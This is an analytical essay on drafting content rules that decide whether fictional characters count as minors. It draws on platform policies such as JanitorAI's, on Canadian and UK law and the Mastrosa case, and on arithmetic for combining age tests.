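The roleplay platform ISEKAI ZERO considers a character's appearance and mentality as well as stated age. Its *Content Rating Guide* allows a character with a "child-like mentality" only in content suitable for general audiences, "regardless of stated age". This rule covers a centuries-old character who behaves like a small child.

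A rule against child-like mentality can also catch some adults. A woman of 40 with an intellectual disability may speak simply, need help with money and love cartoons. She also has forty years of experience and may have a job and a husband. Calling her mentality child-like confuses a limited ability with a stage of life, and a platform that does so tells disabled users that it regards people like them as children. The rule can also catch a man with dementia or an adult android who has only just met human beings.

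The consequences go beyond sexual content because ISEKAI ZERO's general-audience tier also excludes violence, horror, heavy profanity and dark themes. A disabled adult whom moderators classed as child-like could not appear in a war story. A cautious drafter might defend keeping such a character out of erotica, but it is hard to see whom the platform protects by keeping him out of a war story.

A supporter of the rule may worry about consent, since some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot consent to sex. That concern is serious, but it is about capacity, not age. A separate rule against sexualizing people who can't consent would also cover unconscious characters, and it wouldn't treat every disabled adult as incapable of consent.

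The test is also difficult to apply consistently. ISEKAI ZERO promises that moderators answer yes-or-no factual questions and avoid judgment calls, but none of the listed questions is about a character's age or mentality. Elsewhere, the guide classifies content by overall intent and gives moderators final discretion. Using judgment here is fine, but the platform should tell creators that it does so.

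A carefully defined theme is the better starting point of the two approaches because it focuses on how the content uses the signs of youth. A drafter can keep the useful part of the mentality rule by asking whether the story presents the character as a child. Childlike behaviour, which was at issue in the Mastrosa case, can be evidence of this but is not enough on its own.

### How lists of cues fail

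Drafters who dislike such open questions often write a list instead. A list is easy to publish and automate, but it fails in two ways, and fixing one failure tends to cause the other.

Readers infer age from the whole situation, so a writer can remove every listed word and still leave no doubt that the character is a child. Any published list, including JanitorAI's, has this problem. Keeping the list secret only slows people down, because they can compare the requests the service refuses with those it accepts. Honest writers have no reason to avoid the listed words, so as others learn to avoid them, a growing share of what the list catches will be harmless.

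The company may respond by adding more words to its list, but a longer list also catches more fiction about adults. Suppose each cue appears in 3 per cent of ordinary adult romances, independently of the others. The share of romances with at least one of *n* cues is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26 per cent for ten cues and 60 per cent for thirty. Real cues cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise as the list grew. A list that includes family words, soft toys and shyness covers a good deal of fiction about adults.

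Tokyo's first bill had a version of the second problem from the beginning. Because of its catch-all, nobody could escape the rule by avoiding the named cues, but authors also could not know which cues officials would add.

A test works better if it defines the fact that makes a cue important and uses words only as examples. "The character is a pupil at a school that people normally finish by 18" applies whatever the writer calls the school, and it doesn't cover the teacher. The company can still use a word list to select content for closer reading, since a mistake at that stage wastes some reviewing time but doesn't block anyone. But deciding whether the fact is present requires a reader, or a program that can follow a story.

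### Draft wording

For a service that allows some sexual content about adults, the contextual test could read:

1. A character is a minor if the content shows the character, at the time of the scene, as a pupil at a school that people normally finish by 18, or in the care of a parent or guardian because of the character's age. Merely working at a school or visiting one does not count.
2. School-style clothing, a school setting without a clear role, and a family role are evidence that a character is a minor, but none of them is enough alone. Reviewers treat cues that normally appear together as one cue.
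3. Naivety, playfulness and small size carry little weight and do not decide a case without stronger evidence.
4. A disability, or a need for care because of one, is not evidence of age. A separate rule covers characters who cannot consent.
5. Content may not present a character's youth or schooling as the source of sexual interest if it depicts the character as a pupil or a child, whatever age it states.
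6. Words and objects named in guidance are examples. Reviewers look for the fact that they indicate and do not block content because a word appears.

Clause 1 will wrongly block stories about pupils who have already turned 18. A company can accept that, since the group is small and the writer can move the story to a later year. Clause 3 leaves a more serious gap. A writer could convey childhood entirely through behaviour, without a school, a guardian or any description of the body, and a reviewer applying this test alone would have to allow the story.

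## Combining the tests

Each of the three tests misses characters that another would catch, so a company will probably want to use all three. It then needs a rule for cases where the tests give different results.

A rule that uses three tests could block content if any test indicates a minor, if at least two do, or only if all three do. It could also rank the tests, so that the outcome depends on the highest-ranked test that gives a result.

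### Any, all or two of three

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 depict minors. The stated-age test catches 60 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,000. The appearance test catches 85 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent, and the contextual test catches 50 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent, so that for minors and adults alike, an error by one test doesn't change the chance that another test gets the same request wrong.

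Doctors face the same problem when they combine several tests for one disease, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas. Under "any", a character gets through only if no test flags it, which happens for 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 3 per cent of minors and 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 84.6 per cent of adult characters. Under "all", every test must flag a character, so the company catches 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 25.5 per cent of minors. Under "two of three", the combined rate is *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the rates for the individual tests.

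| Rule | Minors caught, of 1,000 | Wrongful blocks, of 99,000 | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 970 | about 15,200 | 6% |
| Two of three | 725 | about 634 | 53% |
| All | 255 | about 5 | 98% |

Moving from "all" to "two of three" catches 470 more minors and adds about 629 wrongful blocks, or 1.3 for each additional minor. Almost any company would accept that. Moving from "two of three" to "any" catches another 245 but adds about 14,600 wrongful blocks, or 59 for each additional minor. A company should therefore choose "any" only if it thinks one missed case is worse than 59 wrongful blocks. It could reasonably think so, since a blocked user can usually revise the request. But only 6 per cent of blocks under "any" are correct, so the company can't fairly treat a block as evidence that the user did anything wrong.

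Böttcher and colleagues conclude that requiring every test to be positive suits rare diseases if the aim is to use few tests and get reliable positive results. Minors are also rare in this example, but a rule that misses 745 of them fails at its main task, no matter how reliable its blocks are.

The company can run the tests one after another and stop once the outcome is certain, without changing these totals. Under "all", testing stops at the first negative result. If the stated-age test comes first, only 1,590 requests reach the appearance test and 609 reach the contextual test. The "any" rule catches the most minors but also requires the most testing. Testing continues until a test flags the request, so in the same order, 98,410 requests reach the appearance test and about 88,270 reach the contextual test.

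### When every requester states an adult age

Now suppose every requester learns to state an adult age and never mentions a lower one. The stated-age test then flags nothing. The "any" rule still catches 925 minors, "two of three" catches 425, and "all" catches none.

When the stated-age test no longer flags any requests, the "any" rule loses only the 45 minors whom that test alone had caught. The "two of three" rule loses 300, because the appearance and contextual tests must now both flag a request. The "all" rule no longer catches anyone. A company that requires all its tests to agree before flagging a request should therefore leave out any test whose result the requester can choose, since the requester could use it to prevent a flag.

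The change also affects the choice between "any" and "two of three". Wrongful blocks fall to about 14,355 under "any" and 495 under "two of three", so "any" now adds about 28 wrongful blocks for each additional minor it catches, instead of 59. If a company collects its figures before people learn the rule, they will make "two of three" look better than it turns out to be.

If requesters also learned to defeat the contextual test, the "two of three" rule would catch nobody, while the "any" rule would still catch the 850 minors whom the appearance test finds. This is a good reason to check generated pictures even when the text tests seem to work well. In prose, where the writer also controls the physical description, a contextual test based on factual questions gives the best protection.

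A company that regularly measures how informative stated ages are, and adjusts how much they count, may still give them too much weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain why in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their economic model, people manipulate data more when a decision depends on it more. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating may settle on a weight of 0.7, which is correct for the behaviour that weight produces. She would make more accurate decisions by committing to a lower weight, such as 0.6. People would then manipulate the data less, so it would become more informative, and a new estimate of the right weight might be 0.75.

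She has to resist that suggestion, because raising the weight would bring the manipulation back. A company would face the same temptation if it gave stated adult ages little weight and its reviewers then noticed that most of those ages were stated honestly.

The model fits content rules imperfectly because it assumes that manipulation declines steadily as the weight falls. Typing an age takes no effort, so people may do it however little it counts. If so, a small weight is little better for the company than none, and the company should not let a stated adult age cancel other evidence that a character is a minor. A stated age under 18 can keep its full weight, because requesters have almost no reason to invent one.

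### When the tests make the same mistakes

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the tests are independent. If artists who draw adults with youthful faces also tend to dress them in school-style clothes, the appearance and contextual tests will both flag the same adult characters. Both tests may also miss a 17-year-old character who looks grown-up and appears in a hotel.

If the contextual and appearance tests made errors independently, a tenth of the contextual test's 4,950 wrongful flags would fall on requests that the appearance test also wrongly flags. If half do instead, the "two of three" rule wrongly blocks about 2,570 requests, four times as many as before. The "any" rule wrongly blocks about 13,200, fewer than before, because more of the errors overlap.

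Suppose also that the contextual test misses 120 of the 150 minors whom the appearance test misses, instead of 75. "Any" now catches 952 minors, or only 880 if everyone states an adult age. The number caught by "two of three" hardly changes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in medicine. When tests tend to agree, "any" finds fewer of the people who have the disease but raises fewer false alarms, while "all" finds more of them but raises more false alarms.

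A company that doesn't know how its tests' errors overlap can still calculate limits on a combined rule's results, using inequalities that Böttcher and colleagues use. In this example, "any" would catch between 850 and 1,000 of the minors and wrongly block between 9,900 and 15,840 requests. "All" would catch between 0 and 500 of the minors. Whatever the overlap, "any" catches at least as many minors as the best single test.

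The overlap can also differ between minors and adults. Böttcher and colleagues examined nine COVID-19 antibody tests. On samples from infected people, both tests in a pair were positive about 40 per cent more often, on average, than independent tests would be. On samples from uninfected people, both were negative about as often as independent tests would be. A company should therefore measure the overlap in missed cases separately from the overlap in wrongful blocks.

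Overlap is likely to be a particular problem if language models carry out the tests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 questions, the models' majority answer was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On the other two sets, the best model did better than the models' majority. On the first set, the models were wrong about 9 per cent of the time even when they were unanimous.

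Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Three tests with the same correlation would be worth 1.7 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, but ten judges were still worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

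Buying models from several companies helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the accurate frontier models they tested, even those from different companies.

These studies may exaggerate the problem for age tests, because all the judges answered the same question from the same evidence, whereas a stated-age test and an appearance test use different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) is a closer comparison. It used three classifiers, built on the same model but given different input, to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The classifiers were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of the time. Their majority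 vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than the best classifier. A majority vote of independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, a gain of nearly eight points.

A company can reduce the overlap by giving each test only its own evidence. The model that estimates age from a character's face should not receive the stated age, because a stated age of 25 may lead it to estimate a higher age than it otherwise would. The requester would then influence both tests through the stated age.

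### Ranking the tests

Under a precedence rule, the highest-ranked test that gives a yes or no decides the case. If the top test always gives one, the company never uses the others, so they are useful only if the top test can also return "unclear". Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical version called "believe the extreme", in which doctors perform a second test only on patients whose first result was indeterminate.

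Suppose the appearance test in the invented example now has two cut-offs. It classes 60 per cent of the minors as clearly under 18, 5 per cent as clearly adult and 35 per cent as unclear. Of the other requests, it classes 1 per cent as clearly under 18, 70 per cent as clearly adult and 29 per cent as unclear. The company first blocks any character with a stated age under 18. It then follows the appearance test where the result is clear and uses the contextual test for the rest.

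If the tests' errors are independent, this order catches 910 minors with about 3,390 wrongful blocks. Once everyone states an adult age, it catches 775 minors with about 2,430 wrongful blocks. It catches more minors than "two of three" in both cases, and it wrongly blocks far fewer adults than "any". The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of precedence, because the appearance test now has three possible results and so provides more information. But the advantage is real if a company can build such a test.

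The result depends heavily on which test takes priority. If the stated age were decisive whether it was adult or minor, the rule would catch nobody once every requester stated an adult age. Evidence that the requester can't easily change should therefore take priority over a stated adult age.

Ranking whole tests is also too crude. The order above would allow sexual content about a character who attends secondary school as a pupil but looks clearly over 30, because the contextual test never gets a turn. The strongest contextual findings have to rank above appearance, and the weaker ones below it. Using the earlier draft tests, a company could rank the findings like this:

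1. A stated age under 18 for the character at the time of the scene makes the character a minor.
2. So does being a pupil at a school that people normally finish by 18, or being in a guardian's care because of age.
3. So does a face and body that, considered together, clearly look under 18.
4. If none of these applies, the character is an adult if the appearance is clearly adult and no weaker cue suggests otherwise.
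5. Any other case is unclear.

The company should apply every test on the list to the same final version of the content. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues prove in *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) that if people can change what they submit between tests, passing the tests one at a time is never harder than passing them all at once, and is sometimes much easier.

### JanitorAI's rule, clause by clause

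The roleplay platform JanitorAI combines all three kinds of evidence in its rule of June 2026. The rule first requires creators to declare the character's age in a permanent field. If the age is missing, vague or defined only by comparison with the user's, JanitorAI treats the character as underage. A moderator can apply most of this clause by reading two fields, and a creator who breaks it by accident can easily fix the mistake.

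Under the next clause, JanitorAI removes an image that appears to show someone under 18 "regardless of any adult age coding". The clause rightly lets a youthful appearance override a stated adult age without letting an adult appearance override a stated age of 15. Moderators still have to decide how old the person in the picture looks. Programs do part of this work, and in December 2025 JanitorAI acknowledged that its automated image moderation produces both false positives and false negatives, and invited users to report them.

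JanitorAI then lists details that contradict an adult age:

- guardianship, or supervision by "adults";
- compulsory schooling;
- describing the character as a "teenager";
- having no clear age;
- wording that separates the character from "the adults";
- excessive emphasis on innocence or childlike behaviour.

These details vary widely in strength, from compulsory schooling to innocent behaviour, but JanitorAI does not rank them and says the list is incomplete.

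JanitorAI's list gives examples of a broader consistency requirement, under which "any inconsistency that calls the stated adult age into question" makes the content non-compliant. This looks like the "any" rule from the arithmetic, which has a high catch rate and many wrongful blocks, except that it covers only inconsistencies that cast doubt on the age. How much it blocks therefore depends on how easily a moderator doubts the stated age.

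Finally, JanitorAI says that a character counts as a minor if the description, with the age left out, gives the "overall impression" of one. This sentence begins with "Basically", as if it summarized the list, but it describes a different test. A character might plainly be a middle-aged accountant except for one line in which his older sister tells him to leave something to the adults. The overall impression is of an adult, but a strict moderator could call the line an inconsistency. A character with none of the listed details could also still seem like a child overall. JanitorAI ends by saying that content breaks the rule when any element creates ambiguity or contradiction, which favours the strict reading of the accountant, though it's hard to believe that JanitorAI wants that result.

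A moderator who disregards a character's stated age must also decide which related details to disregard. If the profile says the character is 25 and left university three years ago, the second detail implies roughly the same age as the first. Ignoring both would remove ordinary evidence about the character's life, but ignoring only the number would leave in a statement that is nearly as easy to type as the number itself.

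Under another passage, a character who loses adult reasoning counts as a minor, whatever their stated age. This is a mentality test, and it has the same problem with disabled adults as ISEKAI ZERO's.

The October 2025 version of JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* had no such list of details and prohibited content if there was "any doubt" about how a character's age was presented. It also gave creators 24 hours to replace a young-looking image, a grace period that does not appear in the June rule. The new list gives creators more warning of what moderators look for. But JanitorAI added it to a general test instead of replacing one, and moderators still make the final decision on characters the list doesn't cover.

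JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, updated in June 2026, states that all content is subject to "moderator review and interpretation" and that decisions are final. JanitorAI gives a general reason for a removal but does not promise a detailed explanation. It may remove as "Minor Content" a character with contradictory signs of age, even if nothing confirms that the character is a minor.

Admitting that moderators use judgment is better than denying it. The shared label is harder to defend, because JanitorAI permanently closes accounts for sexual content about characters it classes as minors. A creator who wrote a confusing profile can receive the same label as one who deliberately depicted a child, and may never learn which line caused the problem. JanitorAI could easily add a separate label for characters of unclear age and reserve the most severe penalty for clear cases.

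### Where judgment comes back

Once each test has a yes or no answer, a program can apply an "any", "all" or "two of three" formula without human judgment. Reviewers need judgment to decide whether the content meets each test, and JanitorAI's rule shows three points where they do.

Whoever applies the rule first has to decide what counts as a cue. Suppose a character with a declared age of 25 lives with her parents, and her mother asks when she will be home. The mother could be supervising her or planning dinner. The rule's list of cues includes "supervision", but the story contains only a question, so someone has to decide whether the question is an example of supervision. Using a program doesn't avoid this decision, because where the program draws the line depends on examples that people have labelled or on the way a model generally interprets the word.

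Then they have to decide how much weight to give the cue. JanitorAI objects to "excessive" emphasis on innocence, so some emphasis is acceptable, but a moderator can't tell from that word how much is too much. A drafter could replace it with a number, such as three mentions, but three mentions may define a character in a short profile and pass unnoticed in a novel. People would also know exactly how many mentions they could include without breaking the rule.

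A company could go further and give every cue a score, then block any character whose total passes a threshold. This would combine the evidence without requiring moderators to judge each case afresh. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is set. A scoring formula with a hundred weights is still a rule if the company fixes the weights in advance, and two moderators who identify the same cues will get the same total.

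Scores also have drawbacks. The company has to choose the weights, and a formula that adds scores will overcount cues that usually appear together, such as a school bag and a school uniform. The company can adjust for that pair, but not for every combination of details that a story might contain. When the total is plainly wrong, the company must either accept the error or let a reviewer override the score, which means applying a standard.

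The hardest of the three decisions is whether two signs conflict. Whether the declared age of 25 conflicts with the secondary school depends on the character's role. No formula given only the results "25" and "school" can determine that role, so somebody has to check the story.

A face that looks 12 conflicts with a declared age of 25, but a merely youthful face doesn't. For faces between those two, the answer depends on what the reviewer thinks is normal for a 25-year-old or, in a fantasy world with its own schools and species, may depend on what the reviewer thinks is normal there. JanitorAI's consistency requirement relies on this judgment but includes little guidance on how to make it.

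### What a strict order can and cannot settle

Supporters of precedence rules can argue that a strict enough order leaves reviewers nothing to weigh, and in many cases they are right. Under the five-step order, a character is a minor if they have a stated age of 15 but an adult body, have a stated age of 25 but attend secondary school as a pupil, or are 300 years old but clearly look like a child. Reviewers who agree on the facts will reach the same result, and writers can work it out beforehand. Adding such an order would improve JanitorAI's rule.

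But reviewers can apply a precedence rule only after they have made the findings it ranks. Step 3 puts a clearly childlike appearance above a stated adult age, so reviewers must first decide whether the appearance is clearly childlike. If one reviewer thinks a drawn character looks 15 and another thinks 20, the rule doesn't resolve their disagreement.

The order is also little help when the conflicting signs are of the same kind. A character may have a childlike face and an adult body, or may be a pupil in one chapter and run a law firm in the next with no indication that time has passed.

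Exceptions cause more trouble. Step 2 classifies a 40-year-old man who returns to secondary school to finish his diploma as a minor. The drafter can add an exception for adults who return to education, but then anyone can claim it for a character who is otherwise a typical pupil. To prevent that, the exception has to require that the rest of the content support the claim. Checking this means considering all the evidence together, so the rule again depends on the overall impression.

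A company can partly reduce this disadvantage over time by turning repeated decisions into smaller rules. If moderators have decided fifty times that a teacher's presence in a school is no sign of youth, the company can make that a rule so that they don't have to consider the question again. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) discusses the same practice in the US, where lower courts develop subsidiary rules for applying an open standard set by the Supreme Court. In several areas of law, the Supreme Court has forbidden this and required lower courts to apply the standard directly each time.

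A company has good reason to be more permissive, since it handles far more cases than a court and needs its moderators to agree. But it should publish the smaller rules. JanitorAI reserves the right not to disclose its internal moderation standards. Yukari Fujimoto complained that officials had used criteria that were not in Tokyo's first bill, and unpublished rules would invite the same complaint.

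The steps don't always settle the case of a character with a declared age of 25, a youthful appearance and a secondary-school setting. If the character is a pupil, step 2 settles it. If the character is a teacher who looks clearly adult despite a youthful face, step 4 settles it. If the story never gives the character a role, and viewers could take the face for 17 or 22, the case reaches step 5 and stays unclear. A sixth step wouldn't help, because the stated age, the appearance and the setting are the only kinds of evidence, and the reviewer has already used all three.

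## Deciding the cases the tests leave open

Some characters' ages stay unclear after a reviewer has applied every test in order. Rules usually decide these cases by overall impression, as JanitorAI's does in a single sentence. This standard doesn't specify whose impression counts, how much of the work that person should read, how much a stated age matters, or what happens if the impression is uncertain. Unless the drafter specifies these points, each reviewer will decide them differently.

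### Whose impression counts

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), a man charged over stories and photographs challenged Canada's ban on possessing child pornography. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban, with two exceptions for material that people create and keep privately. To determine the ban's scope, the Court interpreted a definition covering anyone who "is or is depicted as being under the age of eighteen years", and held that for pictures this includes imaginary people.

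"Depicted" could refer to what the maker intended, what the possessor saw or what a reasonable observer would see. The Court chose the reasonable observer. It reasoned that a picture's danger lies in how someone could use it, for instance to seduce a child, whatever the maker intended. Prosecutors could also rarely prove the maker's intent. If the possessor's view decided the matter, the same picture would be illegal for some people to possess and legal for others.

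All of this reasoning applies to a company's rule too, and it helps with statements a creator makes about a work from outside it. RM11, a platform where creators sell content to fans, requires anyone who uploads an AI-generated character to confirm that the character is an adult. Under the Canadian approach, that confirmation is evidence of what the creator meant and doesn't change what a viewer sees. It may still help a company decide how severely to treat a creator who signed it carelessly.

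A reasonable observer is a legal construct, so a company needs real people or a program to stand in for one. A panel is more consistent than a single reviewer, but mostly for characters whose apparent age is already fairly clear. Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary viewers would take a character to be under 18. One reviewer drawn at random from ordinary viewers would block the picture 80 per cent of the time, a majority of a panel of three would block it 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of a panel of nine 98 per cent. If only 60 per cent of viewers would take the character to be under 18, the figures are 60, 65 and 73 per cent, so even with nine reviewers the result depends partly on who is drawn.

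### Mixed signs

The UK's *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence to possess certain pornographic images of children, including imaginary children. An image counts as showing a child, meaning someone under 18, if it gives that impression. A "predominant impression" of a child is enough even if "some of the physical characteristics shown are not those of a child".

This clause stops a single adult feature from deciding the case. It sets no number of adult features that would change the predominant impression, and the official explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* repeat the wording almost unchanged. A number wouldn't help much, since viewers can usually judge age better from a face than from several lesser features combined.

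The clause on mixed signs covers only physical characteristics, so it doesn't settle how to treat a childlike figure whose caption gives an adult age. Under the general test, the caption probably doesn't count, because the test depends on the impression the image conveys and the caption is outside the image. An age written inside a comic panel is harder to exclude.

A drafter can sensibly take the observer from the Canadian test, since the UK Act does not specify whose impression matters, and the word "predominant" from the UK Act, since the Canadian test gives no special guidance on mixed signs. But neither was written for prose. The UK offence covers only images. The Canadian definition, as it stood in 2001, covered writing only if it advocated or counselled illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, and the Court thought that Nabokov's *Lolita* did not. The most useful case on applying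 an impression test to a novel is Australian.

### The Mastrosa case

Lauren Mastrosa, a Sydney writer, released her erotic novel to 21 advance readers in March 2025. Its main character is an 18-year-old woman who works in a toy shop and roleplays as a small child with an older man. After a complaint, police charged Mastrosa with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material. The test under New South Wales law is whether a person is, appears to be or is implied to be a child, defined as someone under 16.

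According to Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*, a court report for the news agency AAP, Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, said that the character was an adult engaged in a fantasy, and that the law does not prohibit writing about fictitious adults who play such roles. She three times gave the example of a man dressed as a baby on a float at Sydney's Mardi Gras parade.

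The police officer who had read the novel disagreed that the character was always 18. He pointed to an early section, told from the older man's point of view, that refers to her as a small child. But he conceded that the references to sexual touching and intercourse came only in parts where she was 18. The prosecutor argued instead that particular chapters imply she is a child, and that mentioning her adult age elsewhere doesn't change this. He said anyone who tore out those chapters and read them alone would be reading child abuse material.

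In February 2026 the magistrate, Bree Chisholm, found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges. The Independent's *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse* reports that she found the book implied the character was a child, despite repeated references to her being 18. The character's speech, clothing and behaviour were those of a young child. Chisholm thought it important that the book described her in this way "when the sexual activity is occurring".

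In April, Chisholm convicted Mastrosa and imposed an 18-month community corrections order, a sentence served outside prison. Mastrosa also went on the Child Protection Register for eight years. According to Bolza's *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*, Cunneen argued that her client had set out to write an erotic book and made a mistake, and that the copies had since been destroyed. The prosecution said the novel normalized child abuse material and fuelled the market for it. Chisholm accepted that Mastrosa had seemed shocked at her arrest and had co-operated, but said deterring others weighed heavily.

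Mastrosa immediately appealed against both conviction and sentence. Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* reported that Parramatta District Court would take up the case in June 2026. The appeal could change the February ruling, so anyone relying on that ruling would first need to check the outcome.

### What the ruling supports

The ruling comes from a local court and doesn't bind other courts, even if it survives the appeal. It is useful to a drafter for its reasoning.

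The finding supports treating a stated adult age as one piece of evidence that stronger evidence can outweigh. It also suggests that repeating the age adds little. A novelist who states twenty times that a character is 18 gives readers no new information after the first time, and the scenes may still contain repeated signs of a different age. Because the finding rested on words alone, it also shows that someone can apply an impression test to a character with no picture.

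The ruling gives much less support to a rule against youthful adults. Chisholm found that the character resembled a young child in speech, clothing and conduct. A company that cited Mastrosa to block a shy 20-year-old character who lives with her parents would be using an extreme case to decide a borderline one.

### The objection about roleplay between adults

Cunneen's argument raises a problem the drafter can't avoid. Some adults pretend to be children, and a writer can describe them doing it. They pretend by showing signs of childhood, so an adult character who pretends will share many contextual cues with a character who is a child. A reviewer who discounts the stated age and judges by the cues will tend to classify both as minors.

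Her Mardi Gras example is weaker than it first seems because spectators at a parade can see that the man on the float has an adult's body despite his costume, while readers of a novel have only the words. If a scene describes only childlike traits, the stated age is almost the only sign that the character is an adult.

Accepting roleplay as an answer also creates a practical problem. A writer can claim in one sentence that a character is only pretending, just as easily as that she is 18. A rule that treated that claim as decisive would fail in the same way as a rule based on stated adult age.

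Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on the rule's purpose. A rule meant only to protect real children gives no reason to restrict any novel about invented people. If the purpose is to stop content from presenting children as sexual objects, it matters less whether the character is pretending, since the scene may present a child to the reader either way.

A company with that second purpose probably won't want an exception for roleplay, but it can refuse one without calling an adult character a minor.

 

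A theme rule can prohibit sexual scenes that present a character as a child, including an adult pretending to be one. The JanitorAI glossary, for example, lists age-play among the themes its policy on minors covers. A magistrate cannot apply a theme rule instead, because the New South Wales offence depends on whether the character counts as a child.

A theme rule will still block some lawful fiction about adults, but a company's refusal doesn't put the writer on a sex offender register.

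### How much of the work to read

Choosing how much of a work to judge is harder than the prosecutor's image of torn-out chapters suggests. A rule that judged every passage alone would often go wrong. Adult couples use pet names, so a page that contains one and gives no ages may mislead someone who hasn't read the previous page. A rule that judges only the whole work lets a long and plainly adult story outweigh one chapter that depicts a child.

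On a related question, UK courts decide whether an image in a series is pornographic by looking at both the image and its context, so a picture that seems pornographic on its own may not be when it is part of a narrative. The offence does not cover films with an official classification, but an extract loses that protection if someone appears to have taken it mainly for sexual arousal.

These provisions concern whether an image is pornographic. For the age of the person shown, the Act refers only to the impression that "the image" conveys, not to the rest of the series. A drafter should likewise decide separately how much context counts for each question, since a reason to consider surrounding material when judging an author's purpose may not apply when judging a character's age.

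For age, the reviewer should start with the sexual scene and then ask whether facts from elsewhere in the work carry through into it. If earlier chapters show a doctor with patients and a mortgage, they are good evidence that she is an adult as long as the scene shows the same person, but not if it drops everything adult about her except her stated age. The length of the scene should make no difference, because "predominant" in an impression test refers to how the character comes across, not the number of pages.

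### When the impression is still unclear

A character's age can remain unclear for two reasons, which call for different treatment. Sometimes the work leaves out a fact, such as whether a character in a school is a student or a teacher. Other times viewers have all the facts and still disagree, as when half of them think a drawn face looks 16 and half think it looks 21. The default rule for ambiguous cases has to cover both situations.

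| Default | When a fact is missing | When viewers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as a minor | Blocks the teacher along with the pupil | Blocks many young-looking adults |
| Ask for clarification | Can settle the case if the answer changes the content | Seldom helps unless the creator replaces the picture |
| Presume an adult | Allows the pupil whenever the writer leaves out the role | Allows every picture on which viewers are split |

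Criminal courts lean towards the last of these. In *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that an accused person must be acquitted if there is a reasonable doubt about whether a photograph has a sexual purpose. Prosecutors must also prove the other elements of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. RM11 uses nearly the same phrase but resolves doubt the other way, and may remove content that creates "any reasonable doubt about a character's age". Both positions are defensible because a platform's mistakes do much less harm than a court's.

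RM11 goes further by requiring positive signs of adulthood, such as mature facial structure and an adult setting, so a character with no clear signs either way fails. But the policy says only that doubtful content "may" be removed, so a moderator who finds a reasonable doubt must still decide whether to act on it. It would be better for the policy to say that such content "will" be removed.

The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a story about a minor than to block one about an adult. Suppose that 1,000 sexual stories leave out a character's role, and that fuller versions would show 50 of the characters to be pupils and 950 to be adults. Presuming adulthood misses 50 cases, while treating every character as a minor wrongly blocks 950 stories. Presuming adulthood is therefore better only if a missed case is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. More generally, if a missed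 case is *k* times as bad, the company should block whenever the chance that the character is a minor exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). A company that thinks *k* is 59 should block when that chance is above about 1.7 per cent.

Whether asking the user avoids both kinds of error depends on what the company asks. If it asks how old the character is, nearly everyone who wants the content will give an adult age, so the company is in effect still presuming that the character is an adult. Leading questions such as "Is she a teacher?" are worse because they give the user the answer.

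Asking for a revision is more useful, and RM11 reserves the right to do so. If the writer changes the story so that the character teaches classes and goes home to her own flat, the depiction has changed and the reviewer can apply all the tests again. Merely repeating that the character is 25 adds nothing. Reviewers should not offer revision once the work has shown that the character is a minor, because a new job title would then be an attempt to rescue the same content.

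The best default for most services is therefore to block the sexual content while the character's age is unclear and let the creator revise the work. The service then treats the character as a minor for this decision without concluding that the creator depicted one.

### Instructions for reviewers

A well-drafted test can still fail if the people who apply it have had no practice with it. Bolza reported that the officer in the Mastrosa case said police receive no formal training in classifying this material under Commonwealth law. Cunneen argued that officers could therefore each have their own interpretation. Training can teach reviewers to answer the same question, from the same portion of the work, with the same default, though it can't make them much better at guessing ages from faces.

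Instructions to a language model need the same contents, and they should separate the user's intent from whether a character seems to be a minor. xAI's instruction to assume good intent concerns the user, and on the reasoning in *Sharpe*, the maker's intentions don't settle how old a character seems. A model can therefore assume that a user means no harm and still decline to write the scene. This should also make refusals less insulting, since they need not imply that the user wanted something illegal.

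The decision is harder for a model that writes the content, because it has to decide before the story exists. A moderator can read a finished chapter, but the model may have only a request that leaves out the character's role. It can ask an open question about who the character is, or continue the story without sexual content until the role becomes clear. Its instructions should specify which, or it will treat similar requests differently across conversations.

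### Reasons

A reviewer who must write down why a character seems to be a minor has to find support for that conclusion in the work. This requirement will stop some bad decisions and give the creator something specific to dispute. Chisholm cited the character's speech, clothing and behaviour during the sexual scenes, so an appellant can argue that she misread those scenes, considered too little of the book or gave the stated age too little weight.

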